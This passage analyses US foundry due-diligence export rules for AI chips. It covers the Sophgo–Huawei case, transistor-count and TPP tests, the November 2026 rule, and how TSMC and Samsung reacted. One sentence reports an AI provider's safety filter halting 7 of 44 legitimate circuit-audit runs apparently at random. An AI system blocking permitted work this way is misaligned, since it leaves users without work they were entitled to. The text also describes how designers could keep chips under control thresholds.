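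The circuit had also changed. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined* compares photographs of the 910 and 910B dies and finds many similarities but also significant differences, including fewer cores in the 910B. The article still attributes the 910B die to SMIC.

A direct comparison with the 2019 layout would therefore probably have missed the order. Comparing netlists core by core would have had a better chance of catching it, if Huawei had reused much of its core design. The best reference would have been a 910B. That chip was in servers before Sophgo placed its orders, so TSMC could in principle have bought one and had it taken apart. According to one account, TSMC itself noticed the resemblance in October 2024. If so, it could recognise the design once it knew what to look for.

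The chip's physical features would have done little to reveal Huawei's role, since Sophgo designed AI chips of its own. They were better evidence of the chip's performance. When a Chinese company orders a 665-square-millimetre die with arithmetic arrays and HBM connections, the foundry has good reason to ask for proof that the chip does not need a licence.

### What only the packager sees

The original Ascend 910 contained eight pieces of silicon. Tom's Hardware lists a computing die, an input-output die, four stacks of HBM and two dummy dies, which have no working circuits and help fill out the package. Someone with only the computing die's layout could not have known this arrangement.

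The packager sees how many dies go into each package and what memory goes beside them. Epoch AI reports that two versions of Huawei's Ascend 950 share the same computing die. The 950PR has a memory bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes per second, while the 950DT, planned for the end of 2026, has 4. Bandwidth often limits how fast a chip can run a large language model, so products with the same computing die can differ considerably in value.

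The company that tests the finished chips, often the packager, has the most direct evidence of their performance, including how many cores work and at what clock speed. But the customer writes the test program and could have the chips tested at a lower speed than it plans to run them at.

When a foundry makes the dies and an OSAT packages them, the OSAT receives no layout, so it needs the foundry to tell it how many transistors each die has. The foundry can count those transistors but does not know how many dies will share a package. BIS therefore describes the package's total transistor count as "verifiable through communication between foundry and OSAT". The January 2025 rule accepts counts from packagers that BIS has approved, according to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators*.

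Huawei's 910C shows why the total number of transistors in a package matters. In October 2023, BIS told chipmakers to treat a product with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM as a warning sign. Nvidia's A100, made on the same generation of process, has 54.2 billion transistors on 826 square millimetres. At that density, Huawei's 665-square-millimetre die would have about 44 billion transistors, and the 910C, which has two dies, about 87 billion. A foundry that counted the transistors on one die would have found fewer than 50 billion, while the packager would have found far more.

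This is only an estimate, because density varies between designs. When BIS wrote the 2025 rule, it described the same problem, in which a customer orders a die just below the limit and has an OSAT build it into a product that exceeds the performance threshold. BIS had also concluded that some chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors were powerful enough to warrant controls on their own, so a low count did not prove that a die was harmless.

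A foundry can learn something about how a die will be packaged from the connections at its edges. HBM connections indicate that the die will be packaged with HBM, since they have no other use, and a very fast link suggests that it will be joined to another die. The layout does not show how many dies will be joined. The packager knows the number but may be working for the people the rules are meant to stop. If a Chinese company packaged the Sophgo dies, as the suspected copy of CoWoS suggests, TSMC could hardly have relied on that company for an honest count.

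### Objections to closer inspection

A layout is one of a designer's most valuable secrets. TSMC has promised since 1987 never to compete with its customers, and it names customer trust as one of its three main strengths. Academic work on chip security often treats a foundry that analyses layouts as the attacker. *Best of Both Worlds*, for example, combines splitting a chip's manufacture, so that no single factory has the complete layout, with camouflaging the circuit against reverse engineering. A customer who legitimately fears theft might adopt such defences, which would also obstruct an honest inspection.

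The foundry already has the file, however, and its software already examines every shape to check the process rules. A screening program could work similarly inside the foundry's secure systems, extracting the netlist and reporting only a few results, such as the die area, the transistor count, the approximate number of multipliers and whether there are HBM connections. No engineer would need to look at the circuit unless the results conflicted with the customer's description. Contracts that forbid this analysis would have to change, which would be easier if every advanced foundry had the same duty, because customers could not find better terms elsewhere.

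An outside auditor could handle the disputed cases under a confidentiality agreement. O'Gara and colleagues, writing about hardware oversight more broadly, argue that because companies worry about their trade secrets, there should be limits on how third parties may access information and act on it. A design could also leak from the auditor, so it makes sense to keep the number of cases small.

The number of chips a foundry would have to examine closely depends on the false alarms. TSMC made 12,682 products for 534 customers in 2025. As an invented example, suppose that 2,000 of these products used advanced nodes, that 50 of those were data-centre accelerators, and that a screen caught 95 percent of the accelerators while wrongly flagging 5 percent of the other advanced chips. It would flag about 48 accelerators and 98 other chips. Two-thirds of the alarms would be false, but there would be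 only about three alarms a week. Many of the false alarms would probably be gaming GPUs, server processors and network switches from well-known companies, which a foundry could clear quickly. The hard cases would mostly come from unfamiliar customers. A customer who knew about the screen could also design a chip to evade it.

The engineering time for each case is hard to predict. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, GPT-6.1-sol took a median of 37 minutes to audit the small circuit from its layout without human help. The AI provider's safety filter stopped 7 of the model's 44 runs on the audit tasks, apparently at random. A foundry would need a more dependable tool that runs on its own computers, since few customers would let it send their layouts to an AI company.

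A foundry might also prefer not to know, because close inspection costs money, can delay production and may force it to turn down an order. Once it has found a warning sign, it can no longer claim that it didn't know. SemiAnalysis blames TSMC's "weak end customer checks" for Huawei's access to advanced wafers.

TSMC probably has a much stronger interest in keeping its biggest customers happy and delivering on time than in the revenue from a suspicious order. If Sophgo's wafers were worth $500 million, they made up about 0.3 percent of TSMC's combined revenue of roughly $160 billion in 2023 and 2024. Ten customers provided 78 percent of its revenue in 2025, and inspections that concentrated on little-known designers would barely affect them.

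Not knowing that a chip is controlled also gives a foundry only limited protection. TSMC warns investors that it could be found in violation of export law if a customer's product turns out to be controlled and TSMC lacked the required authorisation. But that risk gives TSMC a reason to investigate only if it expects someone else to discover the problem, as TechInsights did with the 910B. An auditor could give the regulator a list of the flagged designs that the foundry had cleared, along with the foundry's evidence for clearing them. Discovery would then depend less on a laboratory happening to buy the right processor.

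## The 2025 US rule that presumes an advanced chip is controlled

Before 2025, a foundry's legal duties depended heavily on what it knew about a customer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) told foundries that if they knew a company on the Entity List was hiding its role in an order behind a third party, they should refuse the order or apply for a licence. A foundry that noticed nothing suspicious could accept the customer's description of the chip. The Foundry Due Diligence Rule of January 2025 instead requires a foundry to treat almost any advanced chip as a controlled data-centre AI chip until it has a specific kind of evidence to the contrary.

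The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the rule on 16 January 2025 and required companies to comply from 31 January. It was an interim final rule, which took effect while BIS was inviting comments. WilmerHale describes the rule's requirements as additional due diligence, so foundries still have to screen for listed companies.

### The chips and companies it covers

The rule applies to logic chips made on the "16/14 nanometer node" or below, and to logic chips from any node that have "a non-planar transistor architecture". Logic chips carry out computation, unlike memory chips. In a non-planar transistor, the part that carries the current stands up from the silicon, usually as a thin fin, instead of lying flat. Most foundries adopted fins at the 16- or 14-nanometre generation, so the two tests mostly cover the same chips. The second also covers chips made on Intel's 22-nanometre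 process, which had fins in 2012. Because foundries choose their own node names, BIS ties "16/14 nanometer" to a chart in a 2016 industry roadmap.

This definition takes in many ordinary chips, such as phone processors, so the rule also provides ways to let them through.

The foundry or packager must presume that a covered chip falls under ECCN 3A090.a and is "designed or marketed for datacenters". The second presumption matters because, as ArentFox Schiff points out, the worldwide licence requirement excludes some less powerful chips that are not meant for data centres. Without it, a customer could avoid the requirement for a mid-range accelerator by calling it a gaming chip.

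Only foundries and packagers have to make this presumption. Once Apple has received its phone processors, for example, it can classify them by their actual performance. The rule covers deliveries within a single country, so TSMC cannot avoid it by handing dies to a customer in Taiwan. The foreign direct product rule gives the US jurisdiction over those dies.

A foundry that can't overcome the presumption has to meet every licence requirement for 3A090.a chips. The licence table in the first version of the rule mistakenly applied the worldwide requirement to everything in the category except 3A090.a. In February 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security corrected the table and confirmed that a chip presumed to fall under 3A090.a needed a licence for any destination.

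That worldwide requirement came from the AI Diffusion Rule, a separate set of export controls issued the same week. The government later said it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026, according to *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight. Between that statement and the rescission, it was unclear whether BIS would have acted over an unlicensed delivery to, say, Germany. A delivery to China was a much clearer risk, because licence requirements for China predated the Diffusion Rule.

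### How BIS measures a chip's performance

To decide whether a chip really belongs in 3A090.a, BIS uses total processing performance (TPP). For each processing unit on the chip:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

The chip's TPP is the sum over all its processing units. MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-and-add operations per second, in trillions. The formula doubles MacTOPS because datasheets usually count the multiplication and the addition separately. The bit length is that of the longest input to the multiplication. Many accelerators can work at several bit lengths, and for these the highest TPP counts. Some can also reach a higher advertised speed by skipping zeros in their data, but BIS uses the speed without skipping.

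Nvidia's A100, for example, has an advertised peak of 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. That figure already includes the factor of two, so the chip's TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992.

A chip falls under 3A090.a if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the area, in square millimetres, of the logic dies made with non-planar transistors. The A100 meets both tests, with a TPP of 4,992 and a performance density of 4,992 ÷ 826 = 6.04.

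The density test covers smaller chips that a buyer could combine into a powerful system. A designer who kept a chip just under 4,800 would need more than 811 square millimetres of silicon to keep its density below 5.92. That area is close to the largest single die that current lithography machines can print.

Foundries have trouble checking a customer's TPP figure, so BIS lets them rely on it only when the customer has trusted status. For other customers, the rule uses the chip's transistor count.

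### Three ways to overcome the presumption

In 2025, a foundry with an order for a covered chip could work through the rule as follows:

1. If the designer is approved or authorized, the foundry can accept its datasheet or another attestation of the chip's TPP and performance density. If those figures put the chip below the 3A090.a limits, the presumption no longer applies.
2. If the foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, it can attest that the finished package is below a transistor limit.
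3. If a packager on BIS's approved list packages the chip, the packager can attest to the same limit.
4. If none of these works, the foundry must treat the chip as a 3A090.a data-centre chip and get a licence or find an exception that applies.

China is one of the embargoed countries (Country Group D:5 in US rules), so a Chinese designer couldn't use the first route but could use either of the transistor routes for a small enough chip. In November 2026, BIS narrowed those two routes for designers without trusted status (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

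The transistor limit depends on the date of the shipment and on whether the package contains HBM. The count must be below these figures:

| Shipment completed in | Package with HBM | Package without HBM |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 or 2026 | 30 billion | 30 billion |
| 2027 | 30 billion | 35 billion |
| 2028 | 30 billion | 30 billion, read literally |
| 2029 or later | 30 billion | 40 billion |

The drop in 2028 is probably a drafting mistake. The text gives a higher limit for shipments "completed in 2027" and another for 2029 onwards, but none for 2028. Another paragraph tells foundries to presume that chips *below* 30 billion transistors are controlled, which contradicts the routes it refers to. BIS's explanation of the rule says "exceeding", which makes sense. The February correction repeated both passages.

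The first list of approved packagers had 24 companies, including specialists such as Amkor and ASE, but also TSMC, Samsung and Intel, which package some of the chips they make. The rule doesn't limit where an approved packager does its work, but a foundry using the second route must package the chip outside the embargoed countries.

A chip that belongs in 3A090.a cannot use the first route, even if BIS trusts its designer, because an accurate datasheet would confirm that the chip is controlled, as Nvidia's would for the A100. But a licence exception called Advanced Compute Manufacturing lets a foundry send such chips to private companies for development, production or storage if the designer is approved or authorized. The recipient must be outside Macau and the embargoed countries, and neither it nor its ultimate parent may be headquartered there.

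### Counting transistors on three chips

BIS gives foundries and packagers two ways to count the transistors on a die. The quick method is:

approximated transistor count = transistor density of the node × die area

The density here is the maximum number of transistors that can fit in a square millimetre on that node. Real designs rarely fill the whole die that tightly, so the result may be much higher than the true count. If the result is still below the limit, the foundry needs no further check. In a close case, it can use standard design software to estimate the transistor count from the layout file, including both active and passive transistors.

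The limit applies to the whole package, so the foundry or packager adds up the counts for all the covered logic dies. The total excludes HBM stacks, which don't count as logic, and dies made on older processes with flat transistors.

The rule does not list a transistor density for each node, so the examples below use the densities of two finished Nvidia chips made by TSMC. The A100, made on a 7-nanometre process, has about 65.6 million transistors per square millimetre. The main chip of the GeForce GTX 1080, a gaming card from 2016, has 7.2 billion transistors on 314 square millimetres at 16 nanometres, or about 22.9 million per square millimetre. Both processes can fit more transistors into the same area, so the quick method would give higher counts than these examples.

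| Chip | Covered logic area | Estimated transistors | Below 30 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's 910B computing die, 7 nm | 666 mm² | 43.7 billion | No |
| GTX 1080 graphics chip, 16 nm | 314 mm² | 7.2 billion | Yes |
| Invented package of four 200 mm² dies, 7 nm | 800 mm² | 52.5 billion | No |

The first chip is the die that TSMC made for Sophgo. As a Chinese company, Sophgo could not have been an approved or authorized designer. The die would pass the transistor test only if it had fewer than about 45 million transistors per square millimetre, and the A100 already has far more than that. TSMC would have had to treat the die as controlled, whoever packaged it. So the rule would have stopped this order, provided that Sophgo placed it in its own name and TSMC followed the rule.

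The gaming chip would be below the limit even with four times as many transistors, but a low transistor count is not enough on its own. If a designer without trusted status has the chip packaged by a company that is not on the approved list, none of the three routes is available. The foundry then has to treat the chip as a data-centre accelerator, although its TPP is only about 280.

In the third example, each die has about 13.1 billion transistors. A package with two dies has 26.2 billion and passes. A package with three has 39.4 billion, which is too many to pass before 2029. From 2029, it passes if it has no HBM.

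The two-die package could also fail under the quick method. Its estimated count reaches 30 billion transistors if the node can fit 75 million per square millimetre, and outside estimates for TSMC's 7-nanometre process are as high as about 90 million. If the package failed, the foundry would have to count the transistors from the layout.

A determined customer could also get a real AI accelerator under the limit. An A100 scaled down evenly to 29 billion transistors would have a TPP of about 2,670 and the same performance density of 6.04, so it would still fall under 3A090.a. Newer designs get more performance from each transistor. Nvidia's H100, from 2022, has 80 billion transistors and a TPP of about 15,800. Scaled down to the same size, it would have a TPP of about 5,700, above the main threshold of 4,800. Real chips don't shrink this evenly, because parts such as memory connections stay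 much the same size, but a chip could fall well below 5,700 and still exceed the lower threshold of 1,600.

BIS considered it very unlikely that a chip under the transistor limit would be an advanced AI chip. That is true of chips in general, since most are phone processors and the like, but less convincing when a customer knows the limit and designs an AI accelerator to stay under it. The accelerator would still be controlled by law, because a low transistor count removes only the presumption. However, the foundry would have the attestation it needed to overcome the presumption, and perhaps no reason to look further.

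### How designers become approved or authorized

Approved designers are companies that BIS has listed by name. The first list had 33, including Nvidia, AMD, Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Broadcom and the Taiwanese company MediaTek. Most are American, and some, such as Boeing and the payments company Block, are not known for their chips. The list included Cerebras but not Groq, another American start-up that designs accelerators.

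A company that wants to join the list applies to BIS with details of its ownership, its government and military ties, the advanced chips it expects to design and the uses it knows of for them. It must also agree to let US officials inspect its premises. A committee of several US agencies reviews the application, looking at the company's export record, its ability to prevent diversion and its relationships with other companies. Companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or an embargoed country cannot join. BIS says they could face pressure to give foundries false information. The committee can later suspend or remove a listed company, and a rejected applicant can apply again.

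Authorized status was meant to let business continue while BIS reviewed applications. Under the original rule, a designer qualified without prior vetting by BIS if it was headquartered in Taiwan or in Country Groups A:1 or A:5, which consist largely of US allies and members of export-control agreements. Neither the designer nor its ultimate parent could be located in Macau or an embargoed country, and the designer had to agree to give the foundry information for reports to BIS.

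From 13 April 2026, a designer would also have had to apply for approved status, and its authorized status would have ended 180 days after it applied. A legitimate company could therefore have lost its status only because the review was slow. Six days before that date, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved it to 31 December. Its *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) says that companies needed more time to apply and BIS needed more time to process the applications. BIS expected the extension to lead to 20 more approved designers.

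### Customer checks and reports

For each authorized designer, the foundry has to complete a vetting form with 21 yes-or-no questions. Some are about whether the company is genuine, such as whether it lacks a website, has an invalid address or makes claims about its size that public records contradict. Others are about whether its name, address, owners or senior staff match US screening lists, and whether any company in its corporate hierarchy has its headquarters in an embargoed country. The rest are about the order, such as whether the quantity is too large for the customer, the price is above the market rate or the payment comes from an unconnected company abroad.

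A "yes" that the foundry cannot explain is a red flag, a warning sign it must investigate before going ahead. If the foundry still can't resolve the red flag, it should ask BIS for advice or apply for a licence, under BIS's general guidance on red flags.

Every quarter, the foundry sends BIS the completed form with the designer's contact details, the products concerned and the quantity of 3A090.a chips sold. The first reports were due on 31 May 2025. BIS put this duty on foundries because there are far fewer of them than designers and packagers. Foundries don't have to report on approved designers, but BIS says they must keep checking those customers too.

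These checks would make a crude front company easier to spot, since a new firm with no website and an order for 100,000 large dies would raise several red flags. But a company like Sophgo, with real products and research centres, could answer many of the questions honestly. The form covers its owners and managers, but the foundry has limited means to find a secret agreement with another company. BIS estimated that the rule's new reporting requirements would add 1,704 submissions and take 385 hours in total, or about 14 minutes each. That may be enough time to fill in a form, but investigating a hidden buyer would take much longer.

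### What the chip industry asked BIS to change

The rule's docket at the Bureau of Industry and Security listed 15 public comments on 15 March 2025. The Semiconductor Industry Association represents companies that earn more than 99 percent of the US chip industry's revenue. In its *SIA Public Comment on January 16 IFR* (2025), the association accepted the need for export controls but argued that the rule covered many harmless chips and that parts of it were impractical.

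The association's broadest request was an exemption for chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors. The GTX 1080 chip would have qualified, whoever packaged it. If BIS was worried that customers could combine small dies, the association suggested limiting the exemption to chips without HBM or fast connections to other dies. The exemption looks reasonable with that limit, because a chip this small is a poor basis for a data-centre accelerator if it can't be combined with others in one package. Otherwise, the four-die package above would need only slightly smaller dies to qualify.

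The association also wanted exemptions for a foundry's own test chips and for multi-project wafers, on which several customers share the cost of making prototypes. A customer usually gets a few hundred dies from such a run. As a fallback, the association proposed an exception for up to 600 bare dies or 10 wafers per customer in each run. Six hundred dies are far fewer than the 2 to 3 million in the Sophgo case, but ten wafers could carry about 800 dies of that size, which is more than the 600-die limit. BIS would also need to stop a customer from joining run after run.

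Another complaint was about timing. When the designer has no trusted status, a foundry needs the approved packager's attestation before it can ship the wafers to that packager. The package does not exist yet at that point, so the packager can only attest to the planned design. The association asked BIS to drop the requirement for shipments to approved packagers. Dropping it seems to carry little risk, since the packager must apply the same presumption before it ships the finished chips.

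The association also asked BIS to leave dummy transistors out of the count, since they do no computing and only keep the manufacturing process even across the die. The rule requires foundries to count passive transistors but does not mention dummies, so a die near the limit could pass or fail depending on how the foundry reads the rule. The association also noted that only the company that assembles a package can verify its transistor count, yet companies that only test chips could join the approved list. BIS could fix both problems without weakening the rule.

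The association's request about subsidiaries is harder to accept. It wanted every subsidiary of an approved packager to count as approved, wherever it was. Failing that, it wanted the parent company's attestation to be enough for chips packaged in an embargoed country. It warned that foreign packagers would otherwise take the business. But a foundry has the most trouble learning what happens to its dies when they are packaged in China, and a parent company abroad may not know either.

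BIS's next change to these provisions, the extension of April 2026, dealt with none of these requests.

### Trusting the designer

The main weakness of a rule that names vendors is that it misses unknown designers. The presumption avoids this because it covers chips from every designer. If BIS is slow to update its list of approved designers, legitimate companies may lose business, but the delay does not exempt anyone from the rule.

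The easiest way to overcome the presumption still depends on who designed the chip. AMD's Epyc server processor of 2019 has about 39.5 billion transistors spread over nine dies. It has no HBM, and its TPP is far below the 3A090.a limits, but it has too many transistors for either of the transistor routes before 2029. AMD is an approved designer, so it can provide a datasheet instead. In 2025, a German start-up with an identical processor could also have provided a datasheet, as an authorized designer, if it agreed to the reports. Holland & Knight notes that designers based in Israel do not qualify for authorized status, so an Israeli start-up with the same processor would have needed BIS's approval or a licence.

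BIS has a sensible reason for treating them differently, because the main danger is a false datasheet, and a company with a long export record and a lot to lose is less likely to provide one. But such a list also favours established companies, and its reviewers have limited time. The eight-month extension suggests that the review was a bottleneck.

Authorized status was weaker protection than approval because it depended on a company's location and its agreement to report. Suppose Huawei had found a willing design company in Taiwan with real staff and products and no visible Chinese owner. The company could have sent TSMC the 910B layout and claimed in the datasheet that the chip's TPP was 1,500. If the vetting form raised no red flags, that datasheet would have overcome the presumption, even though the die had about 44 billion transistors. TSMC would have been relying on its customer's word,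 as it did with Sophgo, though BIS would have had a better record of who the customer was.

BIS could have made this harder by requiring authorized designers to submit a transistor count as well as a datasheet. The foundry could then check the datasheet against the layout whenever the count was above 30 billion, though a count that high would not prove the datasheet false, as the Epyc processor shows.

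## How the November 2026 rule narrowed the exits

Much of the 2025 presumption's effect depended on the worldwide licence requirement for 3A090.a chips in section 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(A) of the export regulations (Federal Register, 2025). The AI Diffusion Rule created that requirement, and BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

### Eighteen months of doubt

Controls in force since November 2023 still required suppliers to get a licence before providing advanced AI chips to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another embargoed country, even if the chips went elsewhere. These controls were weak against customers that hid their Chinese connections.

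Suppose that in late 2025 a Singaporean design company secretly working for Huawei ordered a die with 40 billion transistors from TSMC, for delivery to a packager in Taiwan. TSMC would have had to presume that the die was controlled, because it exceeded the transistor limit and a Singaporean company could not be an authorized designer. But TSMC would not have known of any Chinese parent, so it would have had no reason to apply for a licence under the 2023 control. The only provision that clearly required a licence for a delivery within Taiwan was the one BIS had stopped enforcing. The presumption was meant to prevent a repeat of the Sophgo case, which was very similar to this one.

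When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the deadline for authorized designers in April 2026, it described the presumption as operative and again cited section 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(A). The extension suggested that BIS still considered the rule in effect, so foundries had good reason to keep checking their customers. But BIS did not say whether it would enforce the licence requirement behind those checks.

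On 31 May 2026, BIS issued guidance confirming that the 2023 control still covered subsidiaries of companies headquartered in embargoed countries or Macau, wherever the subsidiaries operated, according to Mondaq's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements*. A foundry could no longer argue that a Chinese company's Singaporean subsidiary was exempt. But the guidance did little about hidden customers, because the 2023 control depends on who is behind an order. In his letter of 6 August, the chairman of the House Select Committee on China asked BIS to clarify the status of the foundry rule.

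The doubt probably made less difference at TSMC in practice than in theory, because TSMC was facing a possible fine of $1 billion or more over Sophgo and had strong reason to be careful. A smaller foundry or packager would have had more reason to take the order.

### A licence requirement tied to the designer

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026. It mainly concerns computing power that Chinese companies rent from data centres abroad. It also formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule, including its worldwide licence requirement, and sets a different licence requirement for foundries and packagers.

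Under the new requirement, a foundry or packager needs a licence to deliver a 3A090.a chip to any destination if the chip's designer is neither approved nor authorized (National Law Review, 2026). This includes chips classified under 3A090.a only because the foundry could not overcome the presumption. The Diffusion Rule's requirement had applied to 3A090.a chips from every designer. TSMC now needs no licence under this provision to send an Nvidia accelerator to Germany, because Nvidia is an approved designer, but it does need one to send an accelerator from a company unknown to BIS.

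This removes the doubt about the Singaporean company. TSMC would need a licence to hand its dies to the packager in Taiwan, even if it had not discovered the link to Huawei.

The rule also closes two of the three routes for overcoming the presumption, but only for some designers. These are the routes based on the number of transistors, which either the foundry or an approved packager could attest to. According to National Law Review, they are closed to a designer that is located in any of the following places or has its ultimate parent there:

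- Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which the United States uses for countries that raise concerns about national security, missile technology or arms embargoes. China is in all three.
- Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that buyers will divert chips.

Such a designer generally needs approved or authorized status. The foundry has to check the designer's location and its ultimate parent separately, so a Chinese company cannot keep using the transistor routes by ordering through a Taiwanese subsidiary.

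The table shows the options for a designer with an ordinary advanced chip that has few transistors and no HBM.

| Designer | Can be authorized | Can apply for approved status | Can use the transistor routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese company | No | No | No |
| Taiwanese subsidiary of a Chinese company | No | No | No |
| Singaporean company | No | Yes | No |
| German company | Yes | Yes | Yes |

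The Singaporean company in the third row may have no connection to China, but until BIS approves it, the foundry needs a licence for every advanced chip the company designs.

BIS also interpreted the 2023 control broadly. The control covers chips supplied "for an entity" headquartered in an embargoed country, and BIS says this has always included indirect purchases, such as a Taiwanese intermediary buying chips on behalf of a Chinese company. Holland & Knight note that BIS advises companies to disclose any violations they committed because they read the control more narrowly. A foundry that relied on an intermediary's address may therefore have to re-examine old orders as well as new ones.

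Unusually, BIS (2026) announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule. BIS will still have to process the licence applications.

### A television chip before and after the change

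Suppose a company in Shenzhen designs a television processor for TSMC's 12-nanometre process. The chip has an 80-square-millimetre die and no HBM. Its small AI unit, which sharpens the picture, can perform up to 4 trillion 8-bit operations per second.

The chip is not a data-centre accelerator on any technical measure. Its TPP is 4 × 8 = 32, which is 2 percent of the lowest 3A090.a threshold, and its performance density is 32 ÷ 80 = 0.4, far below the 5.92 threshold. Even at 35 million transistors per square millimetre, about one and a half times the density of the GTX 1080 chip, the die would have only 2.8 billion transistors, compared with the limit of 30 billion.

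Before 19 November 2026, the order would have gone like this:

1. TSMC presumes that the chip is controlled, because 12 nanometres is below the rule's limit of 16/14.
2. The company is Chinese, so TSMC cannot rely on its datasheet.
3. The company has chosen ASE, an approved packager, to package the chip in Taiwan. ASE attests that the finished package will have fewer than 30 billion transistors.
4. The presumption no longer applies. TSMC sends the wafers to ASE, and ASE ships the finished chips to Shenzhen, both without an AI-chip licence.

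The same order now goes differently from the third step:

1. TSMC presumes that the chip is controlled.
2. It still cannot rely on the company's datasheet.
3. ASE can count the same 2.8 billion transistors, but its attestation no longer helps, because the designer is in China.
4. TSMC has to treat the chip as a 3A090.a data-centre chip. It needs a licence even to hand the wafers to ASE in Taiwan, and the licence exception for chip manufacturing is not available because the designer has no trusted status.
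5. ASE faces the same presumption when it ships the finished chips to Shenzhen.

A US official now has to look at the evidence about the chip, although the chip and the evidence available to the people checking it are the same as before.

The timing could hurt a company that already had wafers in production. According to WilmerHale, shipments already on their way when the rule came out could continue under the old rules if they arrived within 30 days. But a wafer spends months in the factory, so one that TSMC had started in September would not have shipped in time to qualify.

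The television maker that was going to buy the processor would find it easier to buy one from MediaTek or Realtek, Taiwanese companies that BIS has approved as designers. The rule therefore gives Chinese device makers a reason to replace Chinese-designed chips with foreign ones, even in products unrelated to AI data centres.

### How TSMC and Samsung responded

TSMC has confirmed very little, and the details come from unnamed sources. The company told Reuters on 20 November that it was aware of the new rules and would comply with them, and that it does not comment on market rumours.

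The fullest account is a Reuters report, published by The Straits Times as *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs*. Two people familiar with the matter said that TSMC had called a halt to affected orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customers obtained US licences. They had also reviewed TSMC guidance that generally allows affected Chinese designers to use only its 28- and 40-nanometre processes, and only for chips that do not use HBM or require advanced packaging.

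Those conditions are stricter than the presumption, which doesn't cover ordinary 28-nanometre chips because their transistors are flat. A likely reason is that a customer could combine several older dies into something powerful. Google's first TPU, a 28-nanometre chip, had a peak speed of 92 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP was 736. Seven such dies in one package would have a TPP of 5,152, enough to fall under 3A090.a. Without advanced packaging or HBM, the dies would be much harder to turn into a useful accelerator.

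TSMC's guidance also calls for closer checks on where customers operate, who their parent companies and major shareholders are, which packagers they use and how the chips will travel. According to the same two people, the checks also cover orders placed through subsidiaries or intermediaries in Taiwan, the United States, Europe, Japan and South-East Asia. The checks on packagers and shipping routes are particularly useful because the route is the part of the Sophgo case that remains unknown.

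The Financial Times had reported a day earlier, citing several people briefed on the matter, that TSMC and Samsung were suspending some deliveries to Chinese customers while they applied for licences. Asianet Newsable's *TSMC, Samsung Reportedly Suspend Some Chip Deliveries To Chinese Customers* summarises the report and adds that neither company had responded to a request for comment. The suspensions included chips for consumer electronics. TSMC makes phone processors for Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo. Samsung's Chinese customers include ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and Kunlun, Baidu's AI chip unit, but the Financial Times did not establish that Samsung had stopped deliveries to either.

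The disruption may also have spread beyond China. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* relays a Nikkei Asia report that TSMC paused shipments to both Chinese and non-Chinese designers while it reviewed their compliance. The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026) notes that Tom's Hardware did not give the number of shipments or the length of the delay.

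Three news organisations separately reported that TSMC stopped some advanced orders from Chinese designers, and the rule gave TSMC little choice, so this claim is fairly well supported. Reports of conditions on older processes rely on Reuters' two sources. The hold on non-Chinese customers is the least certain, and it could have been a short pause while TSMC checked who owned them.

Foundries had been applying the presumption for 16- and 14-nanometre chips since January 2025, although Tom's Hardware also describes it as new. Most people outside the industry had no reason to notice it while ordinary chips could pass based on their transistor count.

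### What BIS gains

The 2025 rule already covered an order like Sophgo's, so the November rule helps with smaller accelerators. A chip such as the scaled-down A100 can have fewer than 30 billion transistors and still fall under 3A090.a. Before November, an approved packager could have truthfully attested to the low transistor count for a Chinese designer, and TSMC could then have shipped the chip. BIS has closed this gap for Chinese designers.

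Some evidence suggests that the gap mattered. A source with direct knowledge told Reuters that some Chinese AI chip designers still had access to TSMC's 7-nanometre process before 19 November. According to The Straits Times, Reuters could not verify the arrangements, so it is unknown whether those chips were harmless, actually subject to controls, or somewhere in between. But once a foundry had a low transistor count for a chip, it had little reason to find out. BIS now considers the question when it reviews the licence application. A second article in National Law Review (2026) says the rule closes three ways for Chinese companies to obtain advanced computing power: having Chinese-designed chips made abroad, renting computing power, and diverting chips through other countries.

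The rule is less effective against a dishonest designer in a trusted country. A front company in Taiwan with no visible Chinese parent could still become authorized and send a false datasheet, though TSMC's new checks on shareholders and shipping routes might expose it.

### Who bears the cost

BIS created the three routes in 2025 to exclude what it called "the substantial number of low-risk transactions" from the presumption, as the law firm WSGR noted at the time. Most chips from Chinese designers at 16 nanometres and below are presumably still low-risk. BIS has decided to examine them anyway, so the rule's burden depends largely on how quickly BIS can grant licences.

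An industry insider told the Financial Times that BIS would probably approve licences for phone chips, but that the process could delay manufacturing significantly. Even a short delay matters for a phone with a fixed launch date. If BIS refused a licence, the foundry would lose the order. Segye Ilbo's *젠슨황發 美반도체 수출 규제에 삼성·TSCM도 부담* raises this possibility for both Samsung and TSMC.

An exemption is easiest to justify for television chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association has proposed exempting chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors, which would cover the Shenzhen company's processor with almost no harm to security. The exemption would not cover the most advanced phone processors, which can have around 20 billion transistors. For those, BIS could accept a layout-based performance estimate from the foundry or an independent auditor instead of the designer's word.

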